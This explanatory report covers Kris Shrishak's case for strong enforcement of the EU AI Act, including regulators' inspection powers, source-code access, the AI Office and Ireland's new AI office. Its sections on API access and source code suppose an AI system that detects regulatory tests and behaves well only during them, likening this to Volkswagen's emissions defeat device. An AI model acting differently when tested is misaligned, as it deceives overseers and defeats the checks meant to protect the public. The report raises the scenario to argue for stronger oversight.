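# Kris Shrishak on the enforcement of the EU AI Act

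## Who enforces the AI Act, and what Shrishak argues

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages that run to August 2028. The law regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. It also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and leaves most other AI alone. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots.

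Kris Shrishak, a technologist at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), has argued since 2022 that these rules will fail to protect people unless the regulators who apply them have strong inspection powers, independence, money and technical staff.

### Self-assessment first, checks afterwards

Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, someone must establish that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, usually does this.

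High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit. Of these, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can need an outside assessor, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The second group covers AI that works as a safety component of a product regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, if the product itself requires third-party assessment. Even then, where the product law allows it, the manufacturer can follow harmonised standards (technical specifications that carry a presumption of compliance) instead of using an outside assessor.

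When an outside assessor is involved, it is a "notified body". A national notifying authority designates this body, which must be independent of the company it assesses, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a research note for the European Parliament.

Providers also help decide whether the strict duties apply to them. A provider may conclude that its system, though in an Annex III area, poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. It must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration requirement but reduced the information providers must submit.

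The European Commission, which drafted the Act, said in its April 2021 proposal that self-assessment through internal checks could work if "combined with a strong ex-post enforcement", that is, checking systems and imposing sanctions after the systems reach the market. It reasoned that AI was changing fast and that expertise in auditing it was only beginning to build up. Shrishak and an ICCL colleague, Johnny Ryan, quoted the passage back to the Commission in ICCL's letter *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act* (2022), which argued that the draft lacked this strong enforcement.

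One of their examples was the draft's rule that a provider had to report a serious incident only once it had established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. Shrishak and Ryan pointed out that a company could avoid reporting by finding another explanation, which is easy when the AI is one part of a larger system. They wanted a report whenever an AI system was part of what went wrong, including in near-misses. They also wanted every provider of an AI system to register it publicly, not only those who accept the high-risk label. The letter's central point holds even for a reader who favours self-assessment, because the Commission itself had made reliance on self-assessment conditional on strong checks afterwards.

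### Who does what

National regulators called market surveillance authorities do most of the checking after sale. The model comes from product safety law, and they can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Every member state must designate at least one, and there may be a great many in total. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, derives its figure from the Commission's published lists of authorities for regulated products, so the count includes product-safety offices that may seldom deal with AI systems.

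The AI Office, part of the Commission, alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. Providers of these models must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

Since the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office supervises two kinds of AI system as well as models, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out. The first is a system whose provider also provides the general-purpose model underneath it, and the amended law extends this to companies in the same corporate group. The second is a system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online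 platforms. The AI Office enforces the prohibitions and the transparency rules for these systems, while national authorities enforce them for nearly all others. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers AI that the EU's own institutions use.

Suppose a small company builds software that sorts job applications, using another firm's general-purpose model. The AI Office supervises the model, and a national market surveillance authority supervises the software. If the model's developer sells the software itself, the AI Office supervises both, unless one of the law's exceptions for sectors with their own supervisors applies. An employer outside the developer's corporate group who uses the software answers to the national authority in both cases.

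Alongside these regulators are fundamental rights bodies, existing national institutions such as ombudsmen and equality commissions, which Article 77 of the Act gives access to documentation about high-risk AI. CMS put their number at 208. An equality commission that suspected the sorting tool of rejecting women could ask for the provider's documentation. Under the European Union's amending regulation, that request goes through the market surveillance authority, which should answer without undue delay. The regulation does not affect any power the equality commission has under other laws to ask the company directly.

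The European AI Board is supposed to keep all this consistent. It has one representative from each member state, and it can coordinate and advise but cannot overrule a national regulator. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities, and an advisory forum includes members from industry, academia and civil society.

In ICCL's *Market Surveillance Authorities for Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* (2025), a letter to Ireland's enterprise minister, Shrishak wrote that ICCL had acquired material from a lawsuit by US state attorneys general. ICCL believed the material indicated that TikTok's recommender systems harm children in ways the Act prohibits, but it could not complain because Ireland had not said which authority would receive the complaint. Such a complaint would now go to the AI Office in Brussels, because TikTok is a very large online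 platform. The AI Office has since opened an online complaint tool and can investigate breaches, but the amended law makes the platform's own risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point.

### The timetable

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Deadline for member states to designate their authorities; duties on providers of general-purpose AI models apply |
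| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the model rules; transparency rules apply; enforcement of the prohibitions begins |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition applies, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in the products covered by Annex I |

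The AI Act's rules have tended to take effect well before anyone could enforce them. Duties on model providers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until a year later, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The European Commission dates the start of enforcement of the prohibitions to 2 August 2026, eighteen months after they took effect. In a letter to the Irish minister, however, Shrishak treated August 2025 as the deadline for national authorities to be able to enforce them.

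National designations were also late. The Commission may open infringement proceedings against a state that fails to name a market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act*. Yet in March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states, by Marcelin's count.

The last two rows of the table result from the Digital Omnibus. Under the original timetable in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), most of the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026 and the remainder from 2 August 2027. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved them on 29 June. The amendments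 took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III would have begun. They delayed those duties by sixteen months and the duties for Annex I products by a year.

The European Union's amending regulation gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, and national governments missed their deadline for setting up regulators. The second reason is directly relevant to Shrishak's case, since the EU postponed the duties partly because the regulators who would have enforced them were not in place.

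If a company lawfully places even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling that type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The requirements apply in full only if the design changes significantly. Regulators will therefore have to know when a system first went on sale and whether it has changed since, which may be hard to establish for software that is updated constantly.

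### Shrishak's case

Shrishak came to AI regulation from computer security. As a doctoral candidate and then a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, Shrishak worked on applied cryptography, internet security and privacy-enhancing technologies, which include methods for computing on encrypted data. By February 2022 Shrishak was a technology fellow at ICCL, and later became a senior fellow in its Enforce unit, leading the organisation's work on the AI Act and signing the July 2025 letter in that role. Shrishak has also advised legislators, spoken at the European Parliament and testified before the Irish parliament. In May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, Shrishak and Risto Uuk published an article arguing that the Act would not last unless it covered general-purpose AI.

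Shrishak argues that a law that lets companies judge their own systems protects people only if regulators can discover when a company has judged wrongly. To do that, regulators need powers to inspect without warning, staff who understand the technology, and a willingness to confront the companies they supervise. In October 2023, as negotiators were settling the final text, Shrishak asked readers to imagine being a regulator with scarce resources and limited powers. ICCL's *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* (2024), which Shrishak wrote after the Act had passed, called for authorities with an "investigative and sceptical" culture. Throughout, Shrishak uses the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a warning, considering it poorly enforced, especially in Ireland.

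### Three other views

Governments have mostly preferred to give the work to existing regulators. Ireland's government approved a distributed model on 4 March 2025 and named eight public bodies, as Scannell reported in *Ireland Appoints Its AI Act Competent Authorities*. Poland chose a single new authority, which almost no other member state has done, according to Króliński in *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. The distributed model is attractive because existing regulators have relevant expertise. A central bank already knows how lenders score borrowers, and a medical-device regulator knows how a faulty device can harm a patient. Shrishak accepts much of this. The 2024 submission proposed leaving products with their existing regulators and suggested the Central Bank of Ireland or the financial ombudsman for AI in finance. It differed from the government's plan on the prohibitions and most other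 Annex III uses, for which it called for one central authority, such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

Industry groups want lighter regulation. When the AI Office opened, CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, said the Office must keep to a "risk-based approach", in which duties grow with the danger a system poses, and must specify which systemic risks model providers have to assess. CCIA thinks key provisions of the Act already depart from that approach. These demands concern the scope and clarity of companies' duties. Meeting them would leave regulators with less to enforce, but would not settle what an inspector may do when a company is suspected of a breach. The Digital Omnibus moved partly towards industry's position, for example by narrowing the definition of a safety component, which means fewer systems count as high-risk.

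The Commission's answer is more supervision at EU level. It argues that the body already responsible for general-purpose models should also oversee the systems their makers build on them, and that large platforms can do enough harm to need coherent supervision by a single body. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus adopt this reasoning. The Centre for European Reform (2024), a think tank, had given it some support by warning that different kinds of national authority would read the Act differently and repeat the GDPR's problems. The legislators went slightly further than the proposal as Marcelin described it, by including cases where the system and the model come from different companies in the same group. Shrishak was not opposed to a European role either, and the 2022 letter had suggested that the Commission's experts consider a central pool of enforcement expertise.

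Shrishak therefore disagrees with these three positions about what a regulator may do when a company does not want to be inspected, whether that regulator has the staff and independence to do it, and who must act when responsibility for a system is split among several authorities. These questions are narrower than the choice between Brussels and the national capitals.

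## What powers regulators have to inspect AI systems

On 15 February 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft, Shrishak and Johnny Ryan told the Commission that the regulators it planned for AI would have weaker powers than product inspectors in other sectors already had. They compared the planned powers with those in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the European Union's general law on checking products after sale. Article 14(4) lists the minimum powers that every member state must give its market surveillance authorities. Inspectors can demand documents, examine software embedded in a product, make unannounced visits, and enter any premises a company uses for its business. They can also obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, taking them apart to work out how they function.

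Article 64 of the draft AI Act gave authorities narrower powers. They could access the data a provider had used for training and testing, including through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. They could also see source code if they needed it and gave reasons. Shrishak and Ryan, in ICCL's letter, called these powers "much weaker" than the Article 14 minimum and objected that an authority could only request access from the provider.

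Shrishak and Ryan somewhat overstated the gap in regulators' powers. Article 63 of the draft applied Regulation 2019/1020 to AI systems in general terms, so a regulator could have argued that it held the powers in Article 14 of that regulation. But they were right that nobody had adapted those powers to software. Article 14 provides for on-site inspections and physical checks, but an AI system may run on rented servers in another country, leaving nothing to inspect on the company's premises. They wanted the Act to provide explicitly for remote inspections without notice.

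### Why access by arrangement is a weaker check

Suppose a regulator suspects that a hiring tool marks down applicants with foreign names, and the provider offers it an API account for testing. The provider runs the account, so it knows which queries come from the regulator. It could send those queries to a corrected version of the tool, or fix the fault just before testing starts. Even an honest provider decides what the API exposes, and an API that returns only scores will not show how the tool treated past applicants.

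Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and changed how the engine ran. An unannounced inspection of an AI system gives the company no time to prepare and lets the inspector examine the system that customers are using.

Shrishak and Ryan accepted that API access could yield useful information, but they also wanted authorities to have independent means of testing systems, for security reasons. The draft required high-risk systems to withstand attackers, including people who tamper with training data ("data poisoning") or craft inputs that make a model err ("adversarial examples"). This is hard to test if the provider has to schedule the attempt, because real attackers give no notice.

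Shrishak returned to regulators' powers in *Will the AI Act clip the wings of regulators?*, which Euractiv published on 19 October 2023. He urged the law's negotiators to strengthen the regulators and warned that enforcement would otherwise be a struggle. The EU prides itself on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies and governments elsewhere to adopt its rules, but Shrishak wrote that large technology companies would welcome this law and lobby to dilute it further.

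### What the legislators accepted

The legislators gave inspectors most of what the 2022 letter had asked for. They gave the public much less.

| Demand in the 2022 letter | Adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced inspections, entry to premises, reverse-engineering | Article 74(1) applies Regulation 2019/1020 to all AI systems the Act covers | Met |
| Remote inspections without notice | Article 74(5) allows them | Met |
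| Incident reports without first establishing a causal link | Article 73 keeps the link, but a suspicion is enough after a death | Mostly refused |
| Reports of near-misses | No such duty | Refused |
| Public registration of every AI system | Article 49 covers high-risk systems and those that providers exempt themselves | Half met |
| Formal complaints, with deadlines and standing | Article 85 allows complaints, without either | Half met |
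| Judicial remedy against companies | No new individual right to sue | Mostly refused |

The European Union's *Recital 156* resolves the doubt about the draft by stating that the product-safety system applies "in its entirety" and that authorities have all its enforcement powers. Under the amended text of the European Commission's *Article 74*, authorities may use two of those powers remotely: making unannounced inspections, and acquiring and reverse-engineering samples. An inspector can therefore sign up for a service as an ordinary customer, which is a good way to keep providers from showing inspectors a cleaned-up version.

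For high-risk systems, providers must also give authorities full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities' tasks require it. API access remains available for these systems in addition to the inspection powers. An authority that suspects a prohibited practice in a system that is not high-risk must rely on the general powers in Article 14, though these include the power to demand technical data.

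It is less clear what an unannounced remote inspection will look like. An inspector needs credentials to log in to a company's servers, and normally only the company can issue them, so the power will probably amount to a demand for immediate access, backed by the threat of a fine. Reverse-engineering is also harder when the product stays on the provider's servers and the inspector can study only its outputs. Powers will also vary between countries, because Regulation 2019/1020 lets member states require court approval before an authority uses them.

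The adopted Article 73 keeps the causal-link rule that Shrishak and Ryan criticised. It also requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The draft had the same limit, which their letter did not mention. The limit offers some protection against a provider that investigates indefinitely, but it does not help if the provider denies that its system led to the harm, because the Act counts an incident as serious only if the system led to the harm.

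Deaths are an exception, and the provider must report them as soon as it suspects a link to its system, within ten days at most. A provider can file an incomplete report first and finish it later. Once a report arrives, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to *CHAPTER IX*, a copy of the enforcement provisions from the law firm Hannes Snellman. If the incident involves a breach of fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the fundamental rights bodies.

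The law moved away from Shrishak and Ryan's position on near-misses. The Commission's draft had defined a serious incident to include one that might have led to death or serious damage, but the adopted definition covers only incidents that do lead to harm. If a hospital's AI recommends a fatal dose and a nurse catches it, Article 73 does not require the provider to tell anyone, and other hospitals may not learn of the fault. Aviation regulators collect reports of near-misses for this reason. Mandatory reports of every malfunction, which Shrishak and Ryan also requested in their letter, could overwhelm a small authority. That is a fair objection to the wider demand, but a much weaker one to a duty limited to near-misses that could have killed someone.

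The legislators only partly adopted the universal register that Shrishak and Ryan wanted. A provider that exempts its own Annex III system from the strict duties must still register it, but a provider that decides its system falls outside Annex III does not have to.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then removed two items from what self-exempting providers must enter: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available. Outsiders can still see which of the Act's exemption conditions a provider relies on, but not its reasoning. National authorities can demand the full assessment, but journalists, researchers and organisations such as ICCL cannot, and they might have spotted a weak justification in the summary and passed it on. The legislators justified the cut as simplification, although providers must write the assessment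 anyway and summarising it would have taken little extra work.

The draft AI Act contained no complaint procedure, so people could only pass information to an authority. Shrishak and Ryan asked for rights modelled on the GDPR. Individuals and the organisations representing them could complain, and complainants would have standing in the proceedings. Authorities would have to act within set times, and people could take companies to court.

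Article 85 now allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but it sets its own procedures and has no deadline, and the complainant does not become a party to the case. The company under investigation is better protected. Under Regulation 2019/1020, the authority must normally give it at least ten working days to respond before taking a measure, and must tell it the exact grounds for the measure and how to appeal.

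Under the Digital Omnibus, when a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system the Office supervises, the Office must say within four months whether it will act. A person who complains to the AI Office has no equivalent guarantee, although the four-month rule shows that a deadline was possible.

The Act amends the EU's directive on representative actions so that approved consumer organisations can sue over breaches of the Act on behalf of groups of consumers. This could be useful against a chatbot company, but it may not help a rejected job applicant, who is probably not a consumer in the legal sense. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems play a part in decisions that significantly affect them, and existing national remedies, such as discrimination claims, remain available. Shrishak and Ryan had proposed a direct remedy for breaches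 of the AI Act, which none of these measures provides.

The delay to the high-risk rules also affects the provisions on incident reports, full access to training data and access to source code. These provisions apply only to high-risk systems, and the classification rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027.

### The dispute over source code

The final Act gives regulators a narrower power to access source code than the Commission first proposed. The draft required a reasoned request and a need to assess whether the system complied. Article 74(13) also requires the authority to have exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

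Software companies object to source-code access because the code is often their most valuable trade secret, and each additional copy could be stolen or leaked. They also argue that source code is a poor guide to how a modern AI system behaves. A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and the code that runs it may be short and unremarkable. On this view, a regulator who wants to know whether a hiring tool discriminates should test the tool.

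Trade policy reinforced the objection. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, a news report, drew on internal Commission documents that Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The documents showed that the Commission's trade department made several requests to the department drafting the AI Act, and that access was narrowed because of a digital trade agreement. Such agreements commonly forbid governments from demanding source code from foreign companies, with exceptions for some regulatory purposes. They aim to stop states from making the handover of technology a condition of entering their market. A power to inspect source code for safety could also be used to extract technology if it were broadly worded.

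There is a reasonable answer to the secrecy objection. Article 78 requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential, and product inspectors have been able to examine embedded software since Regulation 2019/1020 took effect. The technical objection is stronger, and the companies are largely right about purely trained models. However, most products also contain ordinary code that filters the model's inputs, adjusts its scores and decides what the user sees. That code could include a rule that deducts points for a gap in employment.

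The added condition causes the most trouble when a provider cheats. If a system recognises a test and behaves well during it, the results will look satisfactory, and the authority will struggle to show that testing was insufficient and that it needs to see the code that recognises the test. An inspector who obtained the system as a customer might still notice that it behaves differently outside the test, so the inspection powers that Shrishak and Ryan wanted partly make up for the limit on source code.

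### The AI Office and general-purpose AI models

Shrishak and Ryan wrote before the Act included rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission enforces these rules through the AI Office, using separate powers in Articles 88 to 94.

A case can begin with the AI Office's own monitoring or a request from a national authority. A company that builds products on a model can file a complaint against the model's provider. The scientific panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

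The AI Office can then request documents and information under Article 91. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The provider must give access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Draft procedural rules would make explicit that this access includes model weights and hosting infrastructure, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models under draft rules* (2026). They would also set independence criteria for the experts and give providers at least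 14 days to answer preliminary findings.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market. At several points, the AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, who can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding.

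Finally, regulators can impose fines. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gave only the percentage, which determines the maximum once turnover passes 500 million euros. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros. Providers can face fines on the same scale for refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a request for information, which matters because the whole sequence depends on providers answering.

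These articles do not let the AI Office enter a model developer's premises or inspect without notice. It has to request access to models, the same arrangement that Shrishak and Ryan had criticised for AI systems.

The AI Office's powers over AI systems are much closer to what they wanted. The European Union's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024) already gave it the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Digital Omnibus spelled these out in a new Article 75a. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can now inspect remotely or on site, copy data, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge can check that the measures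 are not arbitrary or excessive but cannot question whether the inspection is needed. A company that refuses to submit to an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

The power to enter applies only to premises in the EU, so remote inspection matters most for systems that American and Chinese companies run from their home countries. The procedure is also unfinished. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk, Shrishak's co-author in 2022, and Eliška Andrš broadly supported the draft rules on limitation periods and access to the case file, but asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. These could include employees or business partners who know what an inspector should look for.

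The AI Office's powers are oddly divided when one company develops both a model and the chatbot built on it. The Office can arrive at the company's Dublin office without warning if it suspects that the chatbot manipulates users in a prohibited way, but it has to ask for access if it suspects that the company has concealed a dangerous capability of the model. Article 75a allows inspection evidence to be used only to enforce the AI Act, so the Office could seemingly use documents from a chatbot inspection in a case about the model. The company would have good reason to challenge that in court.

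## Whether the regulators are independent and properly staffed

A regulator can use powers like these only if its staff understand AI and can pursue a company without risking their budget or their jobs. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that supervision might take 1 to 25 full-time staff in each member state, or 27 to 675 across the EU. In ICCL's 2022 letter, Shrishak and Ryan called the estimate "far too small" and said that experience with the GDPR should have made this evident. They also expected authorities to struggle to recruit experts.

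They gave no figure of their own, so it is hard to tell how wrong they thought the Commission was. But the bottom of the range does not fit the law as adopted. Lynch and Davis (2026) point out in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for the Irish parliament, that Article 70(3) requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. One person cannot know all of that in depth. The top of the range also looks low for a country that divides the work among several authorities. Ireland has designated more than a dozen, and 25 people would be fewer than two for each.

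In ICCL's July 2024 submission to the Irish government, Shrishak proposed sharing experts as one way around the problem. The central authority would employ enough technical experts for its own work and to help the other market surveillance authorities, the sector regulators and the fundamental rights bodies. For specialised questions, these bodies could also call on a pool of outside experts in technology, law and fundamental rights. The state would choose the experts openly and exclude anyone with an actual or perceived conflict of interest with companies the Act regulates.

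The last condition may be hard to meet, because many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for those companies, used to, or depend on them for research money. A strict rule would leave few eligible experts, but that may be better than a larger pool whose advice a company can easily challenge or quietly influence.

The investigative and sceptical culture that Shrishak wanted also depends on how authorities use their staff. According to the submission, a "soft-touch regulator" would fail both to promote responsible use of AI and to protect people from harm. Shrishak was particularly concerned about regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Member states have to provide at least one, and Shrishak wanted a separate unit to run it, with its own money and staff, so that authorities would not take people away from enforcement. The risk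 is real because companies waiting to use a sandbox can complain about delays, while no one complains about an investigation that hasn't started. Officials who have spent months helping a company prepare a product may also be reluctant to investigate it later.

### The survey of July 2025

A year after the submission, ICCL asked Ireland's nine fundamental rights bodies what they had received for their new work. The government had designated them at the end of October 2024, and their powers were due to begin in August 2026. Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers* reported that none of the seven that replied had received additional funding. Law Society Gazette's *‘More resources needed for AI regulators’* (2025) reported that they had no indication that any would arrive soon, and that the government had told some of them it did not intend to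 provide more.

Shrishak said that, as far as ICCL knew, only the Data Protection Commission among the nine had the necessary expertise, and that the others might struggle to train staff who already had full workloads. Shrishak had raised the same concern about the market surveillance authorities two weeks earlier, in ICCL's letter to the enterprise minister. In that letter, Shrishak reminded the minister that the state had to report to the European Commission by 2 August 2025 on whether those authorities had adequate resources.

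The survey is good evidence that, a year before the powers were due, the government had given these seven bodies nothing extra. Public bodies may exaggerate their needs, but they are unlikely to be mistaken about whether they have received a new grant. The survey is much weaker evidence that enforcement will fail, because it covers one country and measures funding, not performance. An ombudsman who receives two complaints a year about AI might cope on the existing budget. The results also leave out the Data Protection Commission, the one body that ICCL considered well prepared, because it and the electoral commission did not reply. The EU's delay to the high-risk rules has since given the fundamental rights bodies more time, since their powers under the Act concern high-risk systems.

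Later statements suggest that the shortage did not end in 2025. Law Society Gazette's *AI office should be independent* (2025) reported that the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, one of the nine, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that it needed dedicated, ring-fenced funding over several years. In May 2026, Dale Sunderland of the Data Protection Commission told a conference that it needed "both staff and technical expertise", according to Law Society Gazette's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026). The Data Protection Commission already had some experience, having dealt with 180 AI products and services in four years, but Sunderland said that the GDPR remained its top priority. Both bodies were asking for money and had an interest in describing their needs as urgent, and we cannot tell from their requests what the government eventually allocated.

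At the same conference, Trevor Fitzpatrick of the Central Bank of Ireland described an "evaluation gap" in which companies are deploying AI faster than regulators, or the industry itself, can measure its capabilities and risks. Hiring more lawyers and case officers would do little to close that gap, which supports Shrishak's emphasis on technical experts.

### The dispute over a national AI office

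In autumn 2025, the Irish government planned to put its national AI office inside the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. Shrishak and ICCL's executive director, Joe O'Brien, opposed this before the Irish parliament's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence. They wanted an independent body like the Data Protection Commission, with its own budget, a commissioner and enough technical experts, according to RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government*. "It should not be housed within any of the Government departments," Shrishak told the committee, as quoted in The Irish Times' *AI use in public services carries ‘high risks’, committee hears*.

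One concern is that the enterprise department's job is to attract and support businesses, including AI companies. Another is that the state uses AI itself, so an official in one department who investigated that use would be investigating colleagues elsewhere in the same government. Shrishak told the committee that the Department of Justice had used three chatbots for questions about immigration and international protection. Freedom of information requests had shown that it held no tender and did no risk assessment or bias tests for any of them.

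Other campaigners had already made this argument about the whole EU. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wrote to the Commission on behalf of 34 civil society groups in *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024). BEUC accepted that regulators of ordinary products might be attached to a ministry, but thought AI was different because governments were under pressure to lead in it and might overlook its harms. One of its examples was Denmark's Agency for Digital Government, which had been chosen to supervise AI and also carried out the government's plans for digital public services. BEUC asked the Commission to state that no government could instruct an AI regulator.

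The AI Act does not clearly go that far. Article 70(1) requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The GDPR is stricter: data protection authorities must act with complete independence and may not take instructions from anyone. A government can therefore argue that a regulator inside a ministry complies with the AI Act as long as politicians do not interfere in its cases. Ireland needs that argument whatever the status of its AI office, because its enterprise minister is formally a market surveillance authority, as Lynch and Davis's list shows.

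The government had practical reasons for its design. According to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), it had left most supervision to existing regulators and wanted one central body to coordinate them, give them access to technical expertise and deal with the Commission. The body would also "drive AI innovation and adoption". Jean Carberry, an official in the department, called this a secondary objective at the May 2026 conference. Ministers have presented innovation and public trust as complementary, and people may well be more willing to use AI that someone has checked. Spain's specialised AI agency also combines supervision with support for innovation. The two roles conflict when an investigation would delay a product that the government wants to promote.

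In December 2025, the parliamentary committee recommended that the office have the necessary independence, resources and technical experts. The committee wanted to prevent conflicts between the state's own use of AI and its support for AI regulators, according to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*. The recommendation was close to ICCL's position, but the word "necessary" left the government to decide how much independence was enough.

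### The AI Office of Ireland in law

The government changed its plan, and by February 2026 its outline of the new law gave the office its own board and chief executive. Parliament passed the law without amendment and President Catherine Connolly signed it on 21 July, according to the law firm Matheson's summary, *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026).

The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) makes the AI Office of Ireland a separate legal body. Under section 9(5), the office "shall be independent in the performance of its functions", and the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, called it a "strong, independent institution" in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). However, this independence is "subject to" the rest of the law, which gives the minister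 considerable influence.

The AI Office of Ireland must take account of the policies and objectives of the government and of any minister. The enterprise minister can also order it in writing to comply with government policies on AI, and such an order has to go before both houses of parliament. The order cannot cover the office's work in coordinating regulators, supporting their joint investigations or helping them find expertise, and it cannot affect the rules for deciding cases and setting fines. It can cover other work, such as promoting innovation.

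These exceptions protect enforcement reasonably well if the office only coordinates other regulators. But Matheson understood that the government also intended to make it a market surveillance authority. The exceptions do not mention inspections, so the wording might allow a minister to make the office follow government AI policy when it chooses which systems to inspect. Article 70(1) of the AI Act would give the office a strong argument against such an order, because EU law takes precedence over Irish law, but the office would have to be willing to use that argument against the minister who funds it.

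The funding arrangements fall well short of the dedicated budget that ICCL wanted. Each year, the enterprise minister decides how much money to give the office, with the consent of the minister for public expenditure. Both ministers also have to agree to its staff numbers, grades and pay. The *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, 2026), an earlier outline of the law, included a levy to fund the authorities that enforce the AI Act, but the final law does not. A levy would have made these authorities less dependent on the annual budget. If regulated companies had paid it, they might have expected a say in how the authorities spent the money, but a rate fixed in law would have limited that risk.

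The minister could also choose the first chief executive, chairperson and board members directly. Later board members must come from candidates recommended by the Public Appointments Service, the state's recruitment body. The first chief executive is Paul Byrne, who came from Ireland's Medical Council and has spent much of his career in professional regulation. The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reported that the government named the board a few days after Byrne's appointment. The law forbids the chief executive from giving parliamentary committees an opinion on the merits of government policy. This rule is common in Irish laws on public bodies, but it could make it awkward for Byrne to tell parliament that the office needs more money.

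During the debate on the law, the opposition deputy Paul Murphy said that the office was "subordinate to the Department of Enterprise", according to the transcript in Videoparlament's *Paul Murphy*. His description is wrong about the office's legal form, since the office can sue, own property and run its own administration, but it is more accurate about funding and policy.

The law only partly adopts Shrishak's proposals on staffing. The office must "facilitate access" to technical, legal and regulatory expertise for other authorities. Lynch and Davis suggest this may be how Ireland intends to meet its duty under Article 70(3). The office could employ experts, as Shrishak wanted, or just keep a list of consultants. Board members must declare their interests and withdraw from decisions that affect them, but the section on consultants and advisers has no such rule. Contracts or general ethics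 rules could fill that gap. In May 2026, less than three months before it was due to open, the office had what the Law Society Gazette described as a skeleton staff.

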